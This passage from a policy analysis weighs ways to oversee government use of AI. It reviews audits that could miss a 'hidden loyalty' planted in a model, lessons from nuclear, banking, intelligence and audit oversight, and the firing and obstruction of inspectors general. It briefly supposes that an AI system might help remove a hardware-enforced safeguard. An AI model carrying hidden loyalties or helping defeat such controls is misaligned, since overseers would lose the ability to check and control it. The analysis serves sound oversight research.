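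METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

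An IG would have a stronger legal position than METR, which sees only what the company agrees to share, but most IG offices lack specialists like METR's. An IG could hire such specialists for a particular investigation and share its access to the records with them. This would work best if neither the agency nor the vendor could veto the findings, although classification would still limit what the public could read.

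Even a good team might miss a hidden loyalty in a model. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that someone has altered a model, and that an audit would catch the alteration 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of an alteration would still be about 3.6%. If the audit caught 90% of alterations, a clean result would reduce the chance to about 0.5%. An IG reporting a clean result should therefore report how often the same method finds loyalties that researchers have deliberately planted in test models. Without that figure, Congress couldn't tell whether the result was good evidence that the model was safe.

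## How embedded oversight has performed elsewhere

Experts who test an AI model see it as it is that day, whereas an overseer inside an agency could watch how officials use it afterward. The best evidence on how well this works comes from other fields, where governments have placed overseers in or near operations for years. These arrangements differ in whether overseers are present during operations, whether they can stop an operation, and how independent they are of the people in charge.

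| Overseers | Present during operations? | Able to stop them? | Independent of the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plant inspectors | Yes | Yes, through their agency | Yes |
| US nuclear weapons safety board | Yes, at half the sites | No | On paper, but the operator controls access |
| US bank examiners | Yes, at the largest banks | Yes, through their agency | Yes, but they rely on the bank for information |
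| British judicial commissioners | No, they review applications | Yes, by refusing a warrant | Yes |
| Dutch intelligence supervisors | Yes, for some cyber operations | Yes | Yes |
| Peruvian auditors | At certain stages | No | Yes |

Several of these cases are well documented because something went wrong, so they are better evidence of how embedded oversight fails than of how often it fails.

### Inspectors who saw the rust

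The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates commercial reactors, keeps resident inspectors at the plants, and can order an unsafe plant to shut down. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had two resident inspectors during the years when acid was eating through the lid of its reactor.

In March 2002, during a shutdown, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Cooling water containing acid had leaked through cracked tubes in the lid. The acid had gone through six inches of steel, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the pressurized water, and it had begun to bulge. NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. Workers found the cavity by chance while repairing the tubes, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

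NRC's inspectors had known about many of the warning signs:

- Unexplained leakage rose in 1998 from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. After a repair in 1999 it was still between 0.15 and 0.25.
- Workers had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they had to do it 28 times.
- Radiation monitors, which normally needed a new filter once a month, clogged hundreds of times.
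- A company official said he had shown one of the inspectors photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid in 2000.

The inspector didn't remember the photographs, but told GAO he wouldn't have thought them significant at the time. The leakage was below NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, and the inspectors thought the company understood the problem and would fix it. They also had several hundred company reports a month to choose from. NRC rated the company a good performer, so the plant got fewer inspections. The regional office was also short of staff. Specialists who might have recognized the pattern never heard about it.

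Being on site therefore did little to shorten the review lag. An observer in an AI project could fail in the same way. They might see engineers change a geofence one week and connect a new data source the next, but not realize what the two changes made possible together.

NRC's power to stop the plant didn't help much either. In August 2001, after inspections at another plant found dangerous cracks, NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the end of March. NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down by December, then compromised on mid-February. It had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so it used guidance meant for changes to a plant's license. GAO's consultants found serious flaws in NRC's risk estimate. The estimate was too low, and even so it exceeded the level NRC generally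 accepted. In its 28-year history, NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, after finding control room staff asleep in 1987.

NRC was much firmer once Davis-Besse had closed. The owner needed NRC's approval to restart the plant, and getting it took two years. By then the owner had replaced the reactor lid and the plant's management, and the shutdown had cost it about $640 million. NRC had much better evidence by this time, since the hole in the lid was plain to see. The burden of proof had also moved from officials, who had needed to justify stopping a working plant, to the owner, who had to justify restarting it. This is a reason to prefer requiring approval before an AI system is used over relying on someone to decide to shut it down.

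NRC's managers endorsed 49 of the 51 recommendations from the agency's own review, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. But NRC disagreed with GAO's recommendation to write guidance for shutdown decisions. NRC is now changing its inspection system again, and a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questions whether the agency has evaluated the combined effect of its reforms, which include a "rebaselined" process for overseeing reactors.

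### Bank examiners and capture

Bank examiners have often understood a problem without pressing the bank to fix it. The Federal Reserve can order a bank to change its practices, and it bases teams of examiners at the largest banks, where they meet managers regularly and see internal reports. After the 2008 financial crisis, the head of the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its examiners hadn't done more.

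Beim's 2009 report, based on interviews with staff, found that examiners deferred too much to the banks. It also found that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors and that the search for consensus weakened their findings. One person told Beim of seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. Capture means that overseers come to share the outlook or interests of those they oversee. Working inside a bank probably encourages it, because examiners who rely on the bank's managers for information have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

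The report relied on recollections after a disaster and had no comparison group. Better evidence comes from *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 paper by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, which compared federal and state examiners who take turns at many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered the ratings of the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often in states with more lenient regulators. *Inconsistent Regulators* traced the difference partly to the weight that state regulators gave to the local economy, and found no evidence that hopes of a job in banking explained it. Overseers can therefore be lenient without being corrupt, because they care about the same things as the people they oversee. Observers at an AI project who were anxious about falling behind China might be lenient for a similar reason.

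Rotating the observers would reduce this risk, but they would then know less about the project. At Davis-Besse, the inspectors' lack of knowledge was the larger problem.

The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, describes examiners who found problems and then took too long to act on them. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had downgraded its management the previous summer but hadn't finished an agreement that would commit the bank to fixing its problems. They had also planned to lower its rating for interest rate risk, a risk that contributed to its collapse. Barr blamed the delays partly on a change in policy that had led staff to gather more evidence before acting.

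On March 9, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to request another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of March 10. Examiners had known about the bank's weaknesses for more than a year, but once the run started they had about a day to act. AI overseers could run out of time just as suddenly if they let a dangerous permission stand while they negotiated over it. Congress could guard against this by making the permission lapse automatically if the agency hadn't fixed a serious problem by a set date.

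### A safety board without a quorum

An observer in a classified AI project would be in much the same position as the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), whose membership rules Hastings-Woodhouse borrows for the proposed AGI project board. The DNFSB oversees safety at the sites that make and maintain US nuclear weapons. Sosson (2026) explains in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* that its job is to advise the Energy Secretary, who both operates and regulates these sites.

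According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board has about 110 staff. Its resident inspectors observe operations at five of the 10 active sites and write weekly reports. The board can't halt work or fine anyone. Its strongest tool is a formal recommendation, which it must publish and the Secretary of Energy must answer in writing.

The staff do find problems. In January 2024 the board reported that Los Alamos National Laboratory hadn't analyzed some possible accidents in moving radioactive material, such as a vehicle going off a cliff. In 2025 it investigated workers' allegations about parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly, and identified 19 possible improvements. But the Energy Department can refuse the board's advice, as it did with a 2019 recommendation on protecting workers from radioactive tritium. Known hazards can also persist for years.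 *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reported that a June fire in one of the sealed cabinets used to handle plutonium was the fourth preventable fire since 2023. Most of the cabinets lacked the automatic fire suppression that the rules require.

Staff who don't work for the operator proved useful during the government shutdown in fiscal year 2026. In an April letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2026) reported that some contractors had continued significant weapons work during the shutdown with little day-to-day observation by the Department of Energy's own safety staff. The board exempts its resident inspectors from such shutdowns.

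The board should have five members and needs three for a quorum, which it lost in January 2025. Patricia Lee has been the only member since October 2025, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). As of summer 2026, President Trump had announced no nominees in his second term, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The Arms Control Association's November briefing, *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), still listed the lack of nominations among the board's problems.

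GAO explains that after a year without a quorum, the board can essentially offer only non-binding advice. It can no longer make formal recommendations or hold hearings. The Secretary never had to follow the board's recommendations, but without these powers the board has lost its main way of forcing the Secretary to explain a refusal in public.

The department has also restricted what the board's staff can see, although the law requires the Secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access". In its July report to Congress, DNFSB (2026) listed eight requests for access that the department had explicitly denied in six months, and called its difficulties with access "the most significant in its history". The department had stopped letting the staff join a regular safety call they had long attended, and had refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from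 nuclear safety rules. The board said the wider access problems had kept it from reviewing equipment that protects nuclear explosives from stray electricity. In April, Lee (2026) had asked the Secretary to grant or formally deny the outstanding requests, but the Secretary had not replied by July. Neugeboren (2026) reported on November 23 that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

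The department explained most of the denials by saying that some documents and meetings concerned decisions it hadn't yet made, and that others covered facilities outside the board's jurisdiction. Some of these objections may be reasonable. But the main point of embedded oversight is to learn about decisions before officials make them, so an exception for undecided matters could remove most of its value.

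In July the board also stopped publishing its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department on how to review them for sensitive information. Funding doesn't seem to be the problem, because the White House requested $45 million for the board in fiscal 2027, up from $42 million.

The Energy Department cooperated fully for most of the past three decades, by the board's own account, so the arrangement can work when the operator wants advice. Officials misusing an AI system would not want advice, and they could weaken a similar board by leaving its seats empty and keeping its staff out of meetings. In November, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the Energy Department's acting IG to review the department's recent changes to 50 directives, which the letter said could weaken safety protections. An after-the-fact reviewer is therefore a useful backup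 when an embedded one loses access.

### British judges who approve warrants

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires two approvals before the most intrusive surveillance can begin, an arrangement known as the "double lock". A minister must issue a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, must then approve it. In urgent cases an agency can start with the minister's approval alone, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days. The prime minister appoints the commissioners for three-year terms and generally can't remove one without a vote of both houses of Parliament.

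The commissioners' office publishes the number of warrants the commissioners refuse, which each year is a very small share of several thousand applications. This could mean that the commissioners approve almost anything. It could also mean that officials prepare their applications carefully because they expect a judge to read them, or that they fix or drop weak ones before the judge decides. The refusal rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to mix a few deliberately flawed applications in with real ones and count how many the judges catch. The same test would work for people who approve requests to use an AI system.

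The commissioners' most serious known failure concerned how data was handled after they had approved the warrants. MI5, the domestic security service, had for years broken the legal rules on storing and deleting some of the data it collected, and it told the commissioners' office only in 2019. In 2023 the court that hears complaints about the intelligence services ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 to April 2019. MI5 had not told the people approving its warrants about the problem, so they had relied on safeguards that weren't working.

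A judge who sees only the application would have the same difficulty with an AI system. The judge might approve a search of one suspect's messages and never learn that the agency had kept everyone else's. The British commissioners' office also employs inspectors who examine the agencies afterward, and they investigated MI5's systems after MI5 admitted the problem. Under GAO's independence rules, the US would probably need separate bodies for approval and inspection.

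### Why the Dutch replaced some approvals

The Netherlands originally relied even more on prior approval. Under a 2017 law, the most intrusive operations needed authorization from a minister and then approval from a three-member commission, the TIB, whose decisions were binding. The TIB rejected a few percent of requests. A separate body, the CTIVD, reviewed operations both while they were under way and afterward, but for most of them it could only make recommendations.

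The intelligence services complained that this didn't suit cyber operations. A foreign hacking group can abandon one server and rent another within hours, so if the services needed new approval for each server, the group could have moved again before they got it. The services also had to describe in advance technical risks that they might understand only once they were inside a system. In 2021 an official evaluation of the law, led by the former diplomat Renée Jones-Bos, recommended more supervision during operations, with binding powers.

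A temporary act adopted part of this approach on July 1, 2024. It covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs aimed at Dutch interests. The TIB still has to approve an operation at the start, but the services can then follow a known target to new devices without seeking its approval again. The CTIVD watches the operation as it proceeds and can order the services to stop and to destroy data they collected unlawfully. The minister can appeal decisions by either body to the country's highest administrative court.

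Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan to reduce prior review. His concern is reasonable, because the CTIVD can stop only what it notices. The supervisors also need enough technical staff to keep up with the operations. It is too early to say which effect matters more, because the act has been in force for less than two and a half years and most of the operations it covers are secret. The act is good evidence that a democracy can give supervisors binding powers during secret operations, but weaker evidence that those powers prevent abuse.

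The Dutch approach would suit AI agents, which might take thousands of steps in an operation. An outside body could approve the agent's purpose, targets and permissions before it started, and supervisors could watch it work and halt it if it exceeded those limits. This works only if most steps are reversible. The supervisors could have the services delete data collected from the wrong server, but they couldn't undo an attack on a power station.

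### Watching public works in Peru

Peru has tried embedded auditing on a much larger scale. Its national audit office runs "concurrent control", in which auditors examine public projects at set stages while the work is under way. They report any problems to the head of the responsible agency, who is expected to correct them, and they publish their reports. They can't halt the project, and their silence doesn't count as approval, which protects their independence if they audit it later.

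The political scientist Paul Lagunes ran a related field experiment, described in *Guardians of Accountability*. He worked with Proética, a Peruvian anti-corruption group, to monitor public works in a randomly chosen half of 200 districts. Only officials in the monitored districts received letters telling them that Proética was watching their projects and that the national authorities supported the effort. Lagunes estimated that the monitoring cut the cost of public works by about half.

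That effect is surprisingly large for a set of letters, and its direction is more believable than its size. Even ending all the theft from Olken's road projects in Java would have saved much less. Peruvian projects may have been more wasteful, or the districts that received letters may have built cheaper things.

The experiment also did not test concurrent control. The monitors mostly worked from a distance, so the result doesn't show that auditors need to be on site. The timing of the audits didn't clearly matter in Olken's study either. In an earlier experiment in a Mexican city, Lagunes found that monitoring building permits changed officials' behavior only once they had reason to think their superiors would act on the findings. This suggests that the expected consequences matter more than where monitors work. It also limits how far the Peruvian result applies to misuse ordered from the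 top, where there may be no superior to fear.

### Which features matter, and how quickly

Overseers were on site during several of the worst failures, so presence alone is a poor predictor of success. Being on site gives overseers a chance to notice problems early if they recognize the signs and can reach someone who will act. Legal power to stop an operation is also a poor predictor. The NRC and the Federal Reserve both had that power but hesitated to use it against operations that were still running and whose managers sounded confident.

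Overseers seem to do better when nothing can start without their agreement. NRC had rarely ordered a working plant to close, but it kept Davis-Besse closed for two years because the plant needed its approval to restart. British warrants also require approval in advance, but the MI5 case shows that someone must also check what happens afterward. Both approvers and those who check afterward need independence, including control over access and appointments. DNFSB is independent in law, but it can't see documents that the Energy Department withholds or fill its own vacancies.

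Six cases are too few to show whether embedded oversight works, particularly as they come from different countries and most concern accidents or waste. It would probably perform worse against deliberate misuse than it has in these fields, because an official who is misusing a system has a strong reason to mislead the overseer, while an operator who makes a mistake usually benefits when the overseer finds it.

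Davis-Besse's inspectors had years to react, the bank examiners had months, and British commissioners have up to three working days to review an urgent warrant. Because none of these overseers had to react in seconds, we can learn almost nothing from these cases about whether a person could usefully supervise each decision at the pace of AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war.

In emergencies that develop in seconds, nuclear plants rely on automatic systems that detect dangerous conditions and shut the reactor down. Inspectors check, over weeks and months, that these systems work and that nobody has disabled them. AI oversight could be divided in the same way. Software would enforce geofences, permission limits and launch codes in seconds, and people would decide whether anyone may change them. The evidence from these cases applies reasonably well to decisions about such changes, because retraining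 a model or widening its permissions usually takes hours or weeks. It doesn't help with an operation that needs no such change.

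## Whether overseers survive conflict with those they oversee

An official who refuses to let engineers change a geofence must keep the job long enough for the refusal to matter. Every overseer inside the executive branch depends on the president or a department head for their post, staff or access to records. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has taken each of these away from some overseers. IG offices have lost more of their leaders, while overseers closer to military operations have lost more of their capacity to work.

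### About 20 removals

On January 24, 2025, four days after his inauguration, President Trump fired a large group of IGs by email. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, says each email gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Pasternak counts 17 firings that day and 21 by March 2026. Dorgelo and colleagues count only Senate-confirmed IGs, and get 15 in the first week and 17 by October 2025. The counts differ partly because Pasternak appears to include acting IGs. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) put the total at "nearly 20" in June 2026, so about 20 is a fair figure. Presidents Obama and Biden removed one IG each.

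A president may legally fire an IG, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to the case. Eight of the fired IGs sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them because they had not shown irreparable harm. Even if she had reinstated them, Trump could have given notice, stated his reasons and fired them again a month later. In October he fired the Export-Import Bank's IG, again without proper notice or any reason.

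The mass firing came too early in the term for most of these IGs to have clashed with the new administration. Three later cases that Pasternak describes are better evidence that conflict can cost an IG the job:

- Trump fired the IG for USAID, the foreign aid agency, one day after the IG warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze had undermined checks on $8.2 billion in aid.
- The acting IG at the Education Department told House committees that the department was denying her documents and interviews. Trump replaced her 12 days later.
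- The acting IG at the Federal Housing Finance Agency was reportedly preparing to tell Congress that the agency wasn't cooperating when Trump fired him in November 2025.

The housing case most closely resembles the misuse of AI that people worry about. The agency's director had accused several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud and referred them to the Justice Department. According to a Reuters report that Pasternak cites, he bypassed the agency's IG to do it. Whatever the merits of the accusations, an official who used an AI model to search government records for opponents' mistakes could bypass an IG in the same way.

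### Fewer staff and fewer reports

IG offices in Cabinet departments lost an average of 19% of their staff between December 2024 and May 31, 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). The Partnership, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, used data from the government's personnel agency. Small offices seem to count as much as large ones in this average, because it is taken across departments. Pasternak used the same agency's data and found that staff across all IG offices had fallen about 12% by an earlier date.

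The Partnership measured output by counting the reports each office listed in its semiannual report to Congress. From October 2025 to March 2026, the average office issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in the same half of the years 2020 to 2024. Offices varied widely. The Education Department's IG issued 66% fewer audit reports, while two departments' IGs issued more than usual. A review of one building also counted the same as a review of a whole department.

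A 43-day government shutdown took up almost a quarter of that half-year, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with hostility to IGs. But investigative reports fell most, by more than half, at the three offices that lost the most staff: Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development. This suggests that staffing mattered too.

The Partnership points out that investigations are mostly discretionary, so a shrinking office drops them first. Executive Functions reports that the Justice Department's IG office cited "limited resources" when it declined to investigate allegedly political firings at the FBI. An inquiry into how officials used a frontier model would usually be discretionary too and would need expensive specialists.

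The replacements are also closer to the people they oversee. Six of the first eight IGs whom the Senate confirmed in Trump's second term had held political or policy jobs in his administrations. Cheryl Mason advised the Veterans Affairs secretary before becoming that department's IG (Katz 2026, *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*). Her office still published the critical review of the department's AI chat tools, so close ties don't prevent all criticism. But that review was about patient safety, and the president had little reason to object to it.

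### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, the US military began attacking boats off Latin America that it suspected of carrying drugs. Platte Moring became the Pentagon's inspector general on December 22, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Platte Moring Assumes the Role of Department of Defense Inspector General* (2025). He later froze his staff's proposal to evaluate the targeting of the boats.

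The freeze didn't last. On May 11, 2026, 251 days after the first strike and 140 days into Moring's tenure, his office told commanders that it was starting an evaluation of whether the military followed its own six-phase targeting process (Department of War Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle*, 2026). Finley (2026) reported in *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* that the evaluation won't examine whether the strikes were legal, which is the main dispute, and that the office gave no completion date. This shows the weakness of compliance audits, because the military could follow all six phases and still carry out an unlawful strike.

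The evaluation was still open on June 30, and the IGs had completed no oversight reports on the operation that quarter, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026). The strikes continued. Finley put the death toll at 193 or more in late May, and Roza (2026), in *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*, put it at 240 or more on November 10. These figures imply a fall from about 22 deaths a month to about eight, but the cause is unclear. The evaluation may have contributed, since the FBI cut back on exigent letters once an IG was examining them. But smugglers had also been switching to land routes and container ships, and the Navy sent three of its ships to help after an earthquake in Venezuela.

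Moring also turned down a smaller inquiry. An Army helicopter had flown near the home of the musician Kid Rock and at a "No Kings" protest against Trump, and Hegseth decided not to pursue the matter. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Watchdog Declines to Probe Kid Rock Flights* (2026) reports that Moring declined to investigate that decision, writing in an April letter that Hegseth had the authority to end any administrative review. The flight may well have been harmless, but an IG who defers to the secretary about military aircraft at a political protest might also defer about the use of drones at one.

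### Eight databases

Joseph Cuffari, the homeland security IG, had more success. In 2024 his fellow IGs had recommended that Biden consider removing him for misconduct, but he was one of the few IGs Trump kept. In February 2026 the department's top lawyer asked Cuffari for a list of his open audits and investigations, and suggested that the secretary could shut down investigations. On March 2 Cuffari wrote to congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. He listed at least eight databases to which the department had revoked or denied access, and wrote that it was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications.

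The databases included records of airline passengers, border screening and immigration enforcement. These would be very useful to an agency that wanted an AI model to track the government's critics, and an IG who couldn't open them would struggle to check whether that was happening. Section 406 already entitled Cuffari to this material, but the department cut him off, and his remedy was to complain.

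The complaint had consequences. Cuffari had been investigating a $220 million advertising campaign about deportations, run under Secretary Kristi Noem. At a hearing, members of both parties challenged her about the campaign and the obstruction, and Trump then fired her in connection with the campaign. That is a bigger result than most IG reports achieve, but it didn't settle the problem. In August the Partnership for Public Service still described significant concerns about interference with the office's investigations. One of the office's semiannual reports had taken nine months to reach the public, about five months longer than the law allows, partly because of shutdowns.

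### Whether Congress decides the outcome

Goldsmith argues in Executive Functions that an IG is especially powerful when both parties in Congress back an inquiry. His best example is the Signal review, which Steven Stebbins, then the Pentagon's acting IG, conducted at the request of the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Stebbins's 84-page report concluded that Hegseth's messages could have put service members and the mission at risk, according to Michigan Public (2025). Hegseth had promised months earlier to overhaul what he called a "weaponized" IG process, but he let Stebbins finish the review, and he kept his own job.

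History gives Goldsmith some support. President Reagan fired all the presidentially appointed IGs on his first day in office in 1981, then reappointed five within about two months after members of both parties objected. Congress did nothing comparable in 2025.

Two cases fit less well. In one, Labor's IG, a former Republican congressman whom Trump nominated, aggressively investigated allegations of misconduct by the labor secretary, and two of the secretary's senior aides resigned. Goldsmith calls this a puzzle because the secretary still seemed to be in Trump's favor. The other is the boat evaluation, which began after Goldsmith wrote. The Defense IG's office said it started the evaluation itself, not in response to a congressional query, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Watchdog Will Probe US Attacks on Boats in the Caribbean* (2026).

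Another possibility is that the outcome depends on whether an inquiry threatens something the president wants. The table compares the two explanations:

| Subject of the inquiry | Known push from both parties in Congress? | Threat to a presidential policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's Signal messages | Yes | No | Critical report |
| Homeland security advertising | Yes | No | Trump fired the secretary |
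| Labor secretary's conduct | No | No | Two senior aides resigned |
| Targeting of boats | No | Yes | Late start, narrow question |
| Freeze on foreign aid | No | Yes | Trump fired the IG |
| Education Department staff cuts | No | Yes | Trump replaced the acting IG |

The explanation based on the president's interest fits all six cases, and the one based on backing from Congress fits five. Six cases are too few to show which is right, particularly since the classifications are debatable. The explanations also overlap, since members of the president's party probably find it easier to support an inquiry into a secretary's spending than one into the president's own program.

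Both explanations predict trouble for overseers when a president has ordered the misuse, unless Congress is willing to oppose the president. An inquiry into a rogue official's misuse of a model would have much better prospects. A legal duty to report can also work without either condition, as the IGs' report on the Iran war showed.

### Overseers closer to operations

The Pentagon has both kinds of overseer, and both have lost staff. Its inspector general's office shrank 14%, from 1,874 people to 1,616, by Pasternak's count. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that independently tests weapons roughly in half and gave it seven days to comply. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list, according to Kane and Chaudhry. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Civilian Protection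 Center of Excellence, which trains and advises the military on avoiding civilian deaths, fell from 40 staff to nine during 2025.

Hegseth also fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in 2025, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Military lawyers advise commanders before strikes, so their role resembles that of an embedded overseer. CNN's Logan Schiciano mentions that some Pentagon lawyers had scrutinized the boat strikes, but the strikes continued, whatever the lawyers advised.

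Earlier involvement plausibly made these offices targets. A tester or a lawyer can delay something that a secretary wants this month, whereas an IG's criticism usually comes later, when it is easier to tolerate. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treated some testing requirements as barriers to remove.

The Pentagon's record fits the idea that early involvement attracts hostility, but weak legal protection might explain the cuts just as well. Hegseth could shrink the testing office with a memo, while IGs have their own budgets and a direct route to Congress. The civilian protection program also came from the previous administration's 2022 plan, which may have been reason enough to cut it. And IGs fared worse at the top, since Trump fired 11 of the 13 who oversaw Cabinet departments.

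Losing embedded overseers probably does more damage than losing an IG, because a new IG can review old files, while the chance to question a strike before it happens is lost for good. It can also leave later investigators with fewer records. In a May 2026 report, the Pentagon's IG found that the Army had stopped funding a database for tracking harm to civilians, and that the department had fully carried out none of the 11 objectives in its civilian protection plan. On the day the report came out, the commander of the Iran war told a senator that there was no way to corroborate published evidence that strikes had hit 22 schools and multiple hospitals. According to Turse's sources, leaders also kept the center's remaining staff from investigating major incidents such as the Minab school strike.

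The IG's office was still working when the embedded office barely was, and it documented the cuts. Wes Bryant, who led the center's assessments of civilian harm until his removal, called the IG's report a "whitewash" because it ignored what he describes as a deliberate effort to shut the program down. He also thinks the center survived only because of pressure from congressional Democrats and the press.

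Some overseers never start work. Kane and Chaudhry write that Congress authorized three AI measures in its defense bill for fiscal 2026: a place to test systems, a team to evaluate them and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for oversight. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed, and the Defense Department had set up none of them while continuing to adopt AI.

### Which protections would hold

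Congress could protect overseers in several ways, and recent events have tested most of them. The most familiar is a rule that a president may remove an official only for cause. IGs have never had this protection. The head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, did, but Trump removed him in February 2025. After *Slaughter*, courts would probably not enforce such a rule for anyone who approves military uses of AI.

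Overseers outside the executive branch are better protected. The president nominates federal judges and the head of GAO, subject to Senate confirmation, but can't fire them. The executive branch can still restrict their access. According to Dorgelo and colleagues, the White House budget office told agencies not to "feel compelled to cooperate at all with GAO". Senate confirmation is an even weaker safeguard when the Senate majority supports the president, as the recent IG confirmations showed.

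A 2022 law limiting whom a president may choose as an acting IG has held up surprisingly well. The choice is generally limited to the office's deputy or another senior official from an IG's office. Goldsmith finds that Trump has followed the law almost every time and has written to Congress to explain his choices, although his letters deny that Congress can limit his power to remove officials. As a result, career staff run most of the offices that lack a confirmed IG. Trump may have obeyed the law because he could still fire anyone he objected to. A similar rule would matter more for an AI board, where a president might otherwise fill an empty seat immediately with a loyal aide.

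Fixed funding alone would give inspectors general (IGs) limited protection. Congress has not, on average, cut IG budgets since fiscal 2024, yet the offices lost about a fifth of their staff because the administration restricted hiring and encouraged people to leave. In the fall of 2025, the budget office also withheld money from the IGs' council. The council's website went offline, along with more than two dozen IG sites it ran, including some that whistleblowers used to report wrongdoing. To be reliable, fixed funding would have to come with a minimum number of staff and a way to pay them that bypassed the budget office.

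Automatic reports to Congress have worked better. Moring, who had hesitated over the boat strikes, still published the quarterly reports on them that section 419 requires. But these reports depend on what agencies disclose. The Lead Inspector General explains that the IGs do not verify most of what agencies tell them, and that agencies review the draft twice before publication. Southern Command said it couldn't provide a full count of strikes for release, so the IGs counted them from public statements. An agency's definitions can also keep information out of a report. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's count of civilians killed by US operations in 2025 excludes everyone who died in the boat strikes. An agency could similarly leave its most troubling searches out of a report on every surveillance use of a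 model by calling them something else.

A president can defeat all these protections by doing nothing, whether by not sending the notice, not nominating anyone or not answering the letter. A rule that work must stop when the overseer is absent would give the government a reason to act. If the Pentagon couldn't have adopted new AI models until the three missing provisions were in place, it would have had a strong reason to meet the deadlines. If work on nuclear weapons had required a quorum at the DNFSB, the president would have had a reason to nominate members.

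The rule would also stop legitimate work. Senators could block a program they disliked by refusing to confirm anyone, and during a war Congress would face heavy pressure to waive the requirement. The rule would therefore suit a short list of actions that are rarely urgent, such as arming drones over American cities or retraining a model that several agencies rely on.

A president determined to ignore the law could ignore this rule as well, unless the system itself enforced it. Suppose armed drones wouldn't launch over a US city without a code from a court. The president couldn't get the code by firing the defense secretary's critics, withholding salaries or leaving an office empty. He or she would have to find engineers willing to remove the requirement, which would take time, and meanwhile any of them could refuse or tell Congress. The president might still succeed, particularly if an AI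 system could do the engineers' work.
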